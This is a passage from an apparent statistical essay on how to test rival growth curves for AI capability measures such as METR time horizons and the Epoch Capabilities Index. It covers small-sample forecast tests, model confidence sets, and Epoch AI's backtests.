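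Revisions to the measures cause a similar problem. METR (2026) did not re-estimate any system from before 2023 on its enlarged task suite. To compare long-run trends, it combined the new estimates with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The combined series had a doubling time of 196 days, the same as before, but fitted a straight line slightly less well. The three early points strongly influence any estimate of the bend, and they come from a different set of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index also changes. In July 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported that seven benchmarks had been added to it.

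One solution is to score each forecast on the version of the measure it predicted. But METR's estimates on the original suite stop with systems from November 2025, so forecasts of 2026 results on that suite cannot be scored this way. Scoring them on the new suite mixes the forecaster's error with the effect of changing the tasks. That effect does not cancel in the loss differential, because a jump in the estimates brings them closer to some forecasts and further from others.

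### When outcomes are not independent

The theory allows some dependence between outcomes, as long as it fades quickly with the time between them. Even when overlapping forecasts meet this condition, each adds less information than an independent forecast would. Someone who makes a one-year forecast every month for three years has 36 forecasts, but if surprises arrive evenly through the year, together they carry about as much information as three independent ones.

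Forecasts can repeat the same error even when they do not overlap. Coroneo and Iacone examined 40 current-quarter forecasts of the US unemployment rate. A no-change forecast is too low while unemployment is rising, and successive loss differentials had a correlation of 0.67. The t-statistic for the survey's advantage over the no-change forecast was 2.83 when the standard error ignored this correlation and 1.81 when it included it. An exponential curve that falls behind an accelerating trend would also err in the same direction with each release.

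Errors in the tasks themselves are worse, because their effect doesn't fade. METR gives new systems mostly the same tasks as old ones, so a wrong estimate of how long a task takes people distorts the result of every system for which that task is neither trivial nor hopeless. If every pair of differentials has a correlation of r, then n of them are worth

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones, and however large n becomes, this never exceeds 1/r. With a correlation of only 0.1, 125 releases would be worth about nine.

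### Rolling windows and nested curves

Rolling windows keep a backtest's later forecasts from benefiting from more data than its earlier ones, but they leave few outcomes to score when the record is short. With 11 record-setting systems, a window of six leaves five outcomes and a window of eight leaves three.

Hansen and colleagues also mention estimating the parameters once, on data from before the evaluation period, and judging the resulting forecasts. This makes every later outcome usable. However, it compares particular fitted curves, not methods of fitting them, and an unlucky initial estimate of the growth rate would count against a curve for the rest of the record.

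The comparison is harder when the curves are nested. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth is a straight line, a + bt, and a simple way to let it bend is to use a quadratic, a + bt + ct². When c is really zero, a short rolling window keeps the two forecasts from converging, because the estimates never become precise enough. Coroneo and Iacone work within this framework, which permits nested models but changes the hypothesis from whether the trend bends to whether a quadratic fitted to a few points forecasts better than a line fitted to the same points.

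The answers can differ. Suppose each fit uses eight quarterly readings, with independent errors of half a doubling, and forecasts one year ahead. Errors in the estimated coefficients give the line's forecast a variance 1.5 times that of a single reading, and the quadratic's forecast a variance 17 times that of a single reading. The quadratic forecasts better only if the trend bends enough for the line's systematic error to outweigh this difference. If the horizon doubles every four months on average, the pace of growth would have to roughly double within the eight quarters, from about 0.5 to 1.0 doublings a quarter. If the trend bends less than that, the line forecasts better even though it has the wrong shape. A line's win over a quadratic in such a backtest is therefore weak evidence that growth is exponential.

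### How a short record can make the set too small

Low power normally makes the set too large, so readers can at least see that the data are uninformative. Underestimating how much the average differential varies by chance does more harm, because the procedure then rejects too easily and may remove the best model from a set still reported as having 90% confidence.

The block bootstrap can underestimate the variance when the record is short. Suppose the forecasts look a year ahead and four outcomes arrive each year, so blocks of four seem appropriate. With 12 outcomes, each artificial record has only three blocks. Even if the outcomes are independent, the averages of these artificial records have only two thirds of the variance they should have, because long blocks from a short record all resemble its overall average. In a comparison of two models, a test with a nominal level of 5% would wrongly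 reject about 11% of the time. Blocks of one would reduce this to 6%, but they would also break up any dependence between outcomes, which is another way to underestimate the variance.

Some bootstraps are still reliable. In simulations by Coroneo and Iacone with 40 forecasts, a pairwise test with bootstrap critical values rejected a true null hypothesis at about the intended rate, even when the data were strongly correlated over time. But METR has measured well under 40 record-setting systems. When a dozen outcomes leave very few models in the set, the excluded models may be much worse, but there is also a serious possibility that the variance was underestimated.

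### Pairwise tests for small samples

The ordinary Diebold-Mariano test compares its t-statistic with the normal distribution, as if the standard error were known exactly. Coroneo and Iacone use two "fixed-smoothing" methods that account for uncertainty in the standard error.

The fixed-b method calculates the standard error from the covariances between outcomes less than M places apart, and gives less weight to more distant pairs. It then sets the threshold according to b, the ratio of M to the number of forecasts. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the threshold is

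1.96 + 2.97b + 0.42b² − 0.53b³

With 40 forecasts, Coroneo and Iacone set M to 6, the square root of the number of forecasts rounded down, which gives a threshold of 2.41. With 12 forecasts, the same rule would set M to 3, and the threshold would be 2.72. The fixed-m method estimates the variance from the m slowest cycles in the differentials and takes its threshold from a t-distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. Its threshold is 2.45 for 40 forecasts and 2.78 for 12.

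These methods greatly reduce false findings. In *ForeComp*, their software package for such tests, Shin and Schor (2026) simulated 75 forecasts made 12 steps ahead by two equally accurate methods. The original test wrongly found a difference in 16% of samples, when the intended rate was 5%, while the fixed-b test did so in 5.2%. The methods also change results from real surveys. Coroneo and Iacone compared 44 year-ahead forecasts of euro-area economic growth from the European Central Bank's survey with a no-change forecast. The test statistic was 2.09 in the survey's favor, which is significant by the ordinary standard. The two small-sample methods gave statistics of 1.84 and 1.54, and neither was significant.

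A higher threshold mostly removes false findings. When Shin and Schor adjusted all the tests to produce false findings exactly 5% of the time, the fixed-b test detected real differences at least as well as the original. But with 75 forecasts, both tests usually missed a real difference. For forecasts one step ahead, the fixed-b test detected it in 13% of samples and the original test in 9%. At 12 steps ahead, both detected it in about 7% of samples, barely above the 5% rate of false findings. With 1,000 forecasts at 12 steps ahead, the fixed-b test detected it in 63% of samples.

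The tests also compare only two forecasts at a time. Five candidates make ten pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for an overall level of 10% would give each pair a level of 1%. With 12 forecasts from each candidate, the fixed-m threshold would then be 4.60, which only very large or very consistent differences could reach. The tests do extend to forecasts that state a whole probability distribution, as many AI forecasts do. *Survey density forecast comparison in small samples* (Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo, 2024) found that the corrected tests also had the right rate of false findings for forecasts of this kind.

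### Updating the set after every release

The ordinary MCS assumes the researcher fixes the number of outcomes in advance and calculates the set once. Someone tracking AI progress will want to recalculate it after every important release, and each recalculation is another chance to eliminate the best model by mistake. Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential model confidence sets*, simulated this with 49 forecasters and 1,000 outcomes. When they repeated the ordinary procedure after each outcome and never readmitted an eliminated model, the share of runs in which a 90% set kept the best forecaster fell to about 80%. It fell much further in a simulation with less regular data.

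The method treats testing as a series of bets. To test the hypothesis that model i is at least as good as model j, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against it on every outcome. Each outcome multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λd, where d is i's loss minus j's and λ is the size of the bet. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, and the probability of ever reaching 10 units is at most 10%. The method averages the results of these bets over all of model i's rivals, corrects for the number of models, and eliminates i if the corrected figure reaches 10. The guarantee holds for any number of outcomes, no matter how often anyone checks the results, and it does not require stationarity.

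The drawback is that more forecasters remain in the set. In the main simulation, the method reduced the 49 forecasters to an average of 8.4 after 1,000 outcomes. In 1,000 runs, it never eliminated the best forecaster, so it was more cautious than 90% confidence requires. For the gap of 0.05 between models A and B, the suggested bet would be λ = 1/4 if the differentials lay between −1 and 1, as differences between Brier scores do. The gambler's money would then grow by about 1.1% per forecast and typically reach 10 units after about 200 forecasts, even before the correction for the number of models.

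Arnold and colleagues applied the method to a real record of about that length: nearly four years of weekly forecasts of US deaths from Covid-19, issued by six models. For the median forecast, the method eliminated only three of the six. It kept two ensembles, which combine other models' forecasts, throughout the period and could not distinguish between them, even though one was supposed to improve on the other.

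A researcher using the method must also decide what "best" means when relative accuracy changes. They can look for models that are best on every outcome, or for models with the lowest average expected loss so far. Under the second definition, a model that has dropped out of the set can return. Arnold and colleagues saw this when comparing methods for correcting wind forecasts at German weather stations. One method had dropped out at many stations, but became competitive again at some of them after the underlying weather model was updated in 2021. Similarly, an AI forecast curve that performed badly before a change of pace could return to the set afterwards.

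The method also requires a limit on how far apart two forecasts' losses can be, or at least on how often extreme differences occur. Squared error in doublings has no upper limit. Absolute error is easier to use, because the difference between two forecasts' absolute errors can't exceed the distance between the forecasts, which is known before the outcome. The Covid-19 study used a loss of this kind on a logarithmic scale, and the same loss would suit time horizons.

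### Pooling across benchmarks

If releases are scarce, a researcher can try to learn more from each one by scoring the forecasts on several benchmarks. Ho and colleagues' method for putting benchmarks on a common scale makes this easier, since it can link systems tested on different benchmarks. Ten benchmarks and 11 releases would give 110 results, close to the 125 needed according to the power calculation.

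But the results for one release are not independent. A system that is unusually capable for its release date will tend to exceed expectations on most benchmarks, and each of those results will favour the same curve. By the same formula for correlated outcomes, if the loss differentials on any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5, ten benchmarks are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and the 110 results are equivalent to about 20. At a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to 58. Even these figures are too high if the releases are correlated. The acceleration that Epoch AI found on three measures may be a case of such dependence, because reasoning systems drove it. Three benchmarks that respond to the same innovation are better evidence than one that it happened, but they are not three independent tests of which curve predicts such changes.

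A safer way to pool is to average the loss differentials across benchmarks for each release and treat the release as a single outcome. Arnold and colleagues did this with the weather data, averaging each day's results over 166 stations before testing. Averaging removes noise specific to one benchmark, so it reduces σ and increases power, while n remains the number of releases. However, the test then compares average loss, and the curve with the lowest average across ten benchmarks may not be the best at forecasting the time horizon. Benchmarks on which every system already scores close to 100% also add almost nothing to the comparison.

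## Rival curves fitted to the time-horizon record

Besides pooling benchmarks, forecasters can get more information from each release by fitting growth curves to METR's thousands of results on individual tasks instead of to a few estimated horizons. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves this way. All four fitted the past about equally well, but three of them gave dates up to two and a half years apart for the same milestone, and the fourth almost never reached it.

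### Four curves for the same results

METR's method has two stages. It estimates a horizon for each AI system, then fits a trend line to those horizons as if they were exact. Moss estimated everything together with an item-response model, a type of model that educational testing has relied on since the 1960s. His model has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with single tasks in place of benchmarks. For an AI system of ability θ and a task of difficulty b, the probability of success p follows from

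ln(p/(1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

where the slope a determines how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. Difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the human time, plus a random amount for each task, because tasks that take people equally long are not equally hard for AI systems. The random part is large. A sizable share of the tasks turned out to be about as hard as a typical task 22 times as long.

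Moss tried four curves for how ability in the model depends on release date. A straight line makes the time horizon grow exponentially, because difficulty follows the logarithm of task length. A quadratic curve makes the horizon grow superexponentially, a power law can make it grow faster or slower than exponentially, and a saturating curve is S-shaped, with a ceiling on ability. The table gives the dates at which each curve reaches a 50% horizon of one working month and of 125 working years. Moss used 125 working years as a possible threshold for the automated coder in the AI Futures timelines model.

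| Curve for ability | Parameters | One month: mean date (95% interval) | 125 years: mean date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | 4 | almost never | almost never |

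Going from a time horizon of one month to one of 125 years takes about 10.5 doublings. On the linear curve, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), so this takes 46 months. On the quadratic, it takes only 25 months, an average of 2.4 months per doubling. Someone who fitted only the linear curve would report a 28-month interval for the 125-year date. The range from the quadratic's earliest date to the linear curve's latest is 63 months, and that excludes the saturating curve.

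Moss also fitted a hyperbolic curve, but his estimate of the date when it becomes infinite hardly moved from his prior, so the results contained almost no information about that date. They were more informative about the power law, which was superexponential when fitted and gave no support to slower-than-exponential growth.

Moss warns that all his intervals are too narrow, because the model treats the human times as known. The dates also assume that difficulty keeps rising linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nobody can check this yet, because none of METR's tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and 125 working years is more than 8,000 times as long.

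### Reading a leave-one-out score

To compare the fits, Moss used the expected log predictive density (ELPD), an estimate of how well a model would predict new results of the same kind. The leave-one-out version is cross-validation that hides one result at a time. It adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the hidden results, so it is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, and higher is better. (Refitting thousands of times would be slow, so software usually approximates the answer from a single fit.)

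Here is an invented example with two models, P and Q, and three results.

| Result | P's probability for it | Q's probability for it | Q's gain, ln(Q/P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.41 |

Q leads by 0.47 points. The gains have a standard deviation of 0.26, so the standard error of their total is 0.26 × √3, or 0.45. The lead is about one standard error, so it could easily be luck. This is essentially the Diebold-Mariano calculation, using a total instead of an average.

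Moss's four curves differed by at most about 6 points. With 228 tasks and at least 14 AI systems, there are roughly 3,200 combinations of system and task, so a 6-point lead is an average gain of 0.002 for each. The lead is hard to interpret without knowing how much the gains vary. If their standard deviation were 0.1, the standard error of the total would be 5.7 and the lead would be unremarkable, but if it were 0.03, the standard error would be 1.7 and the same lead would look like strong evidence.

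Even the standard error is probably too small, because the usual formula assumes independent results. Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI system's repeated attempts at a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, whereas independent attempts would have agreed about 60% of the time. Results on similar tasks also tend to be correlated. When two fitted models make nearly identical predictions, a few unusual results can determine both the lead and its estimated standard error.

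A more serious problem is that this score, like other cross-validation, barely tests the curves as forecasts. When a result is hidden, the AI system's outcomes on up to 227 other tasks still show how capable it was at that date. All four curves pass close to that level, so they give the hidden result nearly the same probability. A backtest would avoid this problem, but it would again be limited by the small number of releases.

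### What METR's researchers replied

In the comments on Moss's post, a METR researcher pointed out that METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that only the linear curve and a slightly superexponential power law would fit the whole period well. Moss then refitted all four curves to the full record. The largest difference between their scores fell from about 6 points to about 3, whereas a real advantage would normally grow as data are added. With the older systems included, the trend also has a visible kink before Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no single smooth curve follows well.

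Most of the discussion was about a second claim in the post, that METR's horizons at 80% success are roughly ten times too long. That claim depends on how "80% success" is defined. Moss's "typical" horizon is the task length at which an AI system has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for that length. His "marginal" horizon is the length at which it succeeds at 80% of all tasks of that length, easy and hard together. Suppose a system has an 80% chance on a one-hour task of average difficulty, but half of one-hour tasks are 3 units easier in log-odds and half are 3 units harder. Its chances are then 99% on the easy half and 17% on the hard half, which average only 58%. At 50% success the gains and losses cancel, so the two definitions agree and the table of dates is unaffected.

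Moss wrote that METR calculates something like the typical horizon. The METR researcher replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal one, because it fits a single curve to all attempts at tasks of a given length, easy or hard. Moss withdrew the statement but doubted that METR's figure matches either definition. For the latest system in the data, probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's were 110 minutes (typical) and 5 minutes (marginal).

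A statistician who works with METR built a similar Bayesian model, also using the marginal definition, and its 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice METR's. He suspected that the difference came from tasks that nobody had timed. Moss's model uses one number for the spread in difficulty, so errors in the guessed times count as differences in difficulty and pull the marginal horizon down. The statistician estimated the spread separately for timed and untimed tasks and used only the timed spread to calculate the horizons. This seems better for predicting success on tasks whose human time is known, but few of METR's longest tasks have been timed.

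The choice of definition also changes the forecasts. With the linear curve, the 80% horizon reaches one month in February 2029 under the typical definition and in October 2030 under the marginal one. With the quadratic curve, the dates are February 2028 and January 2029.

### The case for a plateau

Moss's saturating curve puts a ceiling on ability, so the logarithm of the horizon levels off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) puts the ceiling on the horizon itself. It fits a logistic curve to METR's estimates for 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth in minutes per month is fastest, is 6 June 2025. That date had already passed, whereas METR had argued that a logistic fit would put the inflection point far in the future.

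A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On the original task suite, METR estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The fitted ceiling must therefore have been around 200 minutes.

The logistic curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But squared error in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest systems. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 10% adds about 300 to the total, while missing the original GPT-4's 5.4 minutes by a factor of two adds about 29. This measure also favors the logistic curve, which was fitted to minimize it, while METR's exponential was fitted to minimize errors in the logarithm. The logistic also has three parameters, one more than the exponential, and both curves were scored on the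 data used to fit them. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They consider continued exponential growth plausible too, and they say they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts are, not to produce a rigorous one.

Later estimates were well above the 200-minute ceiling. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the original suite, although the interval, from 110 to 1,268 minutes, included the ceiling. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 was estimated at about 12 hours, and Cotra gives 5.3 hours as the lower end of the interval. That estimate used the enlarged suite, on which GPT-5's estimate was 55% higher than on the original. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives 5.2 hours, still just below the interval. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, well above both the original and the adjusted ceiling, with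 a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

The November results are compatible with a plateau in other kinds of work, because the 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes weaker results on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. AI systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

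Ge and colleagues have a second model, in which capability is the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base term represents the underlying language system, and the reasoning term represents training it to work through problems step by step. Each follows its own logistic curve, and the reasoning term is zero for systems without that training. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for the base term and June 2026 for the reasoning term. The model's projections stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flattened afterwards, so data from the past five months can test this forecast.

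Seven-month doublings from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes in February 2025 give a horizon of roughly 4.7 hours in early July 2026. Reasoning's contribution was then near its midpoint and could at most double. If the base was also close to its ceiling, the total could not go much beyond nine or ten hours. The 27 hours in the November report is far above that limit, though on different tasks. On the January suite, Opus 4.6's point estimate of 12 hours is also above it, but the estimate's interval extends below that limit.

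The general idea, that progress is a series of technologies which each level off, is harder to test. Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a product of logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Growth continues until the last technology levels off, but it slows each time an earlier one does, so doubling times should get longer. METR's estimates instead got shorter, from 196 days for the record since 2019 to 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. An unexpected new technology can explain such an acceleration, and Ge and colleagues account for reasoning this way. But a theory that can add another curve whenever growth speeds up will fit any record. Ge and colleagues accept that the forecast then depends on whether another breakthrough of the same size is coming, which cannot be determined from the data.

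### Why a high R² is weak evidence

METR's exponential trend has an R² of 0.98, meaning that a straight line accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Almost any curve that rises steadily for years is close to a straight line by this measure, so the high R² is not decisive evidence that the trend is exponential.

Suppose the growth rate had tripled between the first release and the last. Let u be time, running from −1 at the start of the record to 1 at the end, and let the logarithm of the horizon be u + u²/4. The growth rate is then 1 + u/2, which rises from 0.5 to 1.5. If releases are evenly spaced and the measurements are perfect, the straight part has a variance of 1/3 and the bend has a variance of 1/180, so a straight line fitted to this curve has

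R² = (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/180) = 60/61 = 0.98

A strongly superexponential trend would therefore produce METR's R². Noise in real data also lowers R², which leaves less room for a bend, but a smaller bend would be even harder to see. For example, if the growth rate doubled over the same period, R² would be 0.993.

Comparing the R² of different curves helps only a little. More flexible curves have an advantage, and an R² calculated in minutes is not comparable with one calculated in logarithms. A large gap is still informative, but it is hardly surprising that an exponential fit much better than a straight line in METR's 2025 comparison, since the quantity grew from seconds to an hour.

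METR's rejection of hyperbolic growth in the same comparison can only apply to a restricted version of the hyperbola. In the formula H₀ × (1 − t/T)^(−k), increasing T and k in proportion brings the curve arbitrarily close to an exponential, so a hyperbola with both parameters free must fit at least as well as an exponential. The record can exclude only an end date T that is too soon, which agrees with Moss's finding that the results hardly changed his prior for the date.

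### Horizons also depend on a model

All the curves so far rest on human task times, and most also treat METR's horizons as data, though each horizon is an estimate from a statistical model of success rates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how much the choice of statistical model affects the estimate for Opus 4.6, the most capable system measured at the time.

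| Change to the analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7.2 hours |
| Correct for random errors in task times | 7.6 hours |

The first change improves Opus 4.6's performance but shortens its horizon. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The effect is strongest for the best systems because there are few long tasks to constrain the other end of the curve.

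Failures on a few longer tasks can also lower a horizon estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) traced the low estimate to tasks of two to four hours, where the system failed every time. That range had only six samples, most of them cybersecurity contests.

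The correction for errors in task times matters most for the shape of the trend. METR's longest task times are probably too long on average, because the highest values in any noisy set tend to be overestimates. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise to the times, seeing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% but made little difference to systems before Opus 4.5. An error that raises only the newest points makes an exponential look superexponential. At Moss's doubling time, 36% is less than three months of growth, but it falls at the end of the record, where it most affects the estimated bend. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

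Other corrections would raise the estimates. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. He also noted that stronger professionals may have taken on the harder tasks, though he could not test this without more data from METR. If they did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, the newest systems' horizons are too low, and true growth is faster than the estimates suggest.

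### Where human time is a poor guide to difficulty

METR's model of success rates assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. The flexible curve that Nguyen and Fithian fitted to all 26 AI systems drops this assumption. It replaces the logarithm of task length with a function f that can only rise:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

A fuller version also gives each task its own difficulty, which varies around f, and allows for similarities between tasks in the same family and between repeated attempts.

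In both versions, f is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI system, a 30-minute task in METR's suite is on average not much harder than a 2-minute one. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch covers almost four doublings, which would take about 17 months at Moss's rate.

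The new estimates differ most from METR's for six systems, mainly from the GPT-4 era, whose time horizons METR put between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Predictions of hidden results also improved most for these six systems. For most individual systems, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence for the new curve comes mainly from pooling all 26. The old and new methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest systems.

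Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend but question what is growing exponentially. Their model produces an ability score for each system as well as a horizon. After rescaling, the ability scores match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the model's own horizons do. METR's straight line may therefore describe ability better than it describes the task length AI systems can handle. If ability has risen steadily and f is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, the true horizon would have risen quickly through that range and then slowed down. A curve fitted to such horizons could show a burst of progress in the middle of the record even though ability grew steadily throughout.

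The same problem could return at longer task lengths, since there is no particular reason for f to stay straight beyond 30 hours. If f flattened again, the horizon would rise sharply with little improvement in ability. If it steepened, the horizon could stall while ability kept rising. Two forecasters could therefore agree completely about future ability and still disagree by years about when the horizon reaches one month. Settling that disagreement would take results on longer tasks rather than closer study of past progress, because f does not involve release dates.

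### Which shapes remain possible

Growth by a fixed number of minutes per month does not fit the record, even for the recent period, which Ge and colleagues thought might be linear. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR's estimates rose by about 13 minutes a month. At that rate, the leading horizon would have been around 3.5 hours when Opus 4.6 came out, well below 5.3 hours, the lower end of METR's interval for that model. A logistic curve that levels off near three hours also falls below that interval.

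A single exponential from 2019 to the present is doubtful, but the evidence against it depends on which tasks are used. On the original suite, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 129 to 211 days, which includes the long-run doubling time of 196 days. On the enlarged suite, the interval was 107 to 161 days, entirely below 196 days. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from the new suite.

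If the acceleration is real, either a smooth superexponential curve or a kink between two exponentials could explain it. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR enlarged its suite, argues for a kink. It estimates growth at about 3x a year before 2024 and about 10x a year since, and forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Moss did not fit a curve with a kink, so his comparison does not test this explanation.

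Tenfold growth a year means a doubling every 3.6 months, the same figure that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November. We would expect this if growth had settled at a new constant rate, and there is no sign of the predicted slowdown. The doubling time is also longer than the 89 days METR estimated in January for the period since 2024, so there is no sign that doubling times are still shrinking. But the two estimates come from different tasks, and a gently bending curve could easily produce both.

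A plateau at a higher level also remains possible. On a logistic curve with ceiling C, the doubling time at horizon H is 1/(1 − H/C) times its initial value. If the ceiling were one working month (167 hours), the doubling time would have increased by only 19% when the horizon reached 27 hours. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 has an upper limit 23% above its central value, so a 19% increase could go unnoticed. The measurements so far are compatible both with a horizon that reaches one month in 2027, as in the earlier part of the quadratic curve's interval, and with one that approaches one month but never reaches it.

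## Backtests that keep several growth curves

Moss scored his curves by hiding individual task results, which barely tests how well they forecast. In its April 2026 study *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI backtested eight growth curves by fitting them to past data and scoring them on later releases. It kept every curve that scored close to the best. This is probably the nearest anyone has come to a model confidence set for AI progress, but Epoch AI used a different rule for keeping curves, which can keep too few.

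### How the backtest worked

Epoch AI used four measures of capability, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. It built the other two from results on individual questions, using the same kind of item-response model as Moss. One combines several mathematics benchmarks, and the other uses WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which an AI system gets five attempts to submit working code without outside tools.

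The eight curves are ordered roughly from slowest to fastest growth. Here y is the measure of capability and t is the number of years since the first data point.

| Curve | Formula | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | constant pace |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning systems, another for the rest | a jump, then a new constant pace |
| Piecewise linear | one line, or two with a break between them if BIC prefers that | at most one change of pace |
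| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b e^(ct) | acceleration that itself speeds up |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | infinite at t₀ |

Because the time horizon is already in logarithms, the exponential curve means something much faster than exponential growth in hours.

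Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. The first includes only systems that set a record on release. The second includes the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two give a value for every day, one by carrying the current record forward until a new system beats it and the other by drawing a straight line from each record to the next. The straight lines prevent frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

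Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, scored its predictions of later releases, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The first cutoff was January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. At each step, Epoch AI calculated the root mean squared error for the next data point and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It decided in advance to use the six-month error as its main measure, so it could not later pick the forecast period that favored a particular curve.

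### What the backtest found

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the reasoning split gave the best forecasts. Reasoning systems started from a higher level than other systems and improved two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves forecast nearly as well on each measure, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The main conclusions held in all four versions of the data.

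The size of the acceleration also depends on the curve. In a separate analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the pace rose by 90% in April 2024 on the ECI and by 40% in October 2024 on the time horizon. April 2024 is about five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning system, so reasoning may not fully explain the acceleration. Epoch AI notes that around the same time, companies were also using more computing power to run their systems and more reinforcement learning to train them.

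WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such a restricted setting. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress on less checkable work may not have sped up either. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning systems, so the backtest could easily have missed a change in pace.

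The reasoning split also benefited from hindsight that a backtest can't remove. Each curve's parameters came only from the training window, but Epoch AI chose the list of curves in 2026. A forecaster in January 2024 would not have known to draw a separate line for reasoning systems, and could not have estimated its slope until at least two of them existed. The result supports the split as a description of what happened, but gives much weaker evidence that a forecaster could have used it at the time. Scoring the April curves on systems released since then would be a fairer test.

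Six months also gives the reasoning split, with its constant pace, little time to diverge from a quadratic, whose pace rises. A small lead after six months is therefore weak evidence of which will be closer in 2030.

### How a curve enters the best-performing set

For each measure and version of the data, Epoch AI first found the curve with the lowest average error at six months. It then re-ranked the curves after removing one observation at a time or, for the daily data, a continuous block of 10% of the points. A curve entered the "best-performing" set if it beat the original leader in at least 5% of these altered datasets. Epoch AI calls this "an approximate technique rather than a formal statistical test".

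The 5% is the minimum share of removals in which a curve must rank first to enter the set, not a significance level. With 20 or fewer observations, as with METR's 11 record-setting systems, each removal is at least 5% of the total, so a curve needs to rank first only once. In the daily data, a single day can also be enough to admit a curve. In a record of 800 days, a day near the middle falls inside 80 of the 721 possible 80-day blocks, or 11% of them, so a curve enters the set if removing that day moves it into first place.

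The rule therefore shows whether the leader's advantage depends on one release or one short period. This is useful when a single surprising system could decide the result, but the rule doesn't show how much the ranking would vary with new outcomes.

### Why a stable ranking can still be luck

The difference is easiest to calculate in a simplified version, where removing an outcome deletes its losses but does not change the fitted curves. Removing one outcome then reverses the ranking only if that outcome contributed more than the leader's entire advantage. In the earlier three-model example, A led B by an average of 0.05 over 12 forecasts, or 0.60 in total. For the ranking to reverse, A would have to beat B by more than 0.60 on a single forecast, which is almost three standard deviations above the average. So B would almost certainly be left out of the best-performing set, even though its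 MCS p-value was about 0.40.

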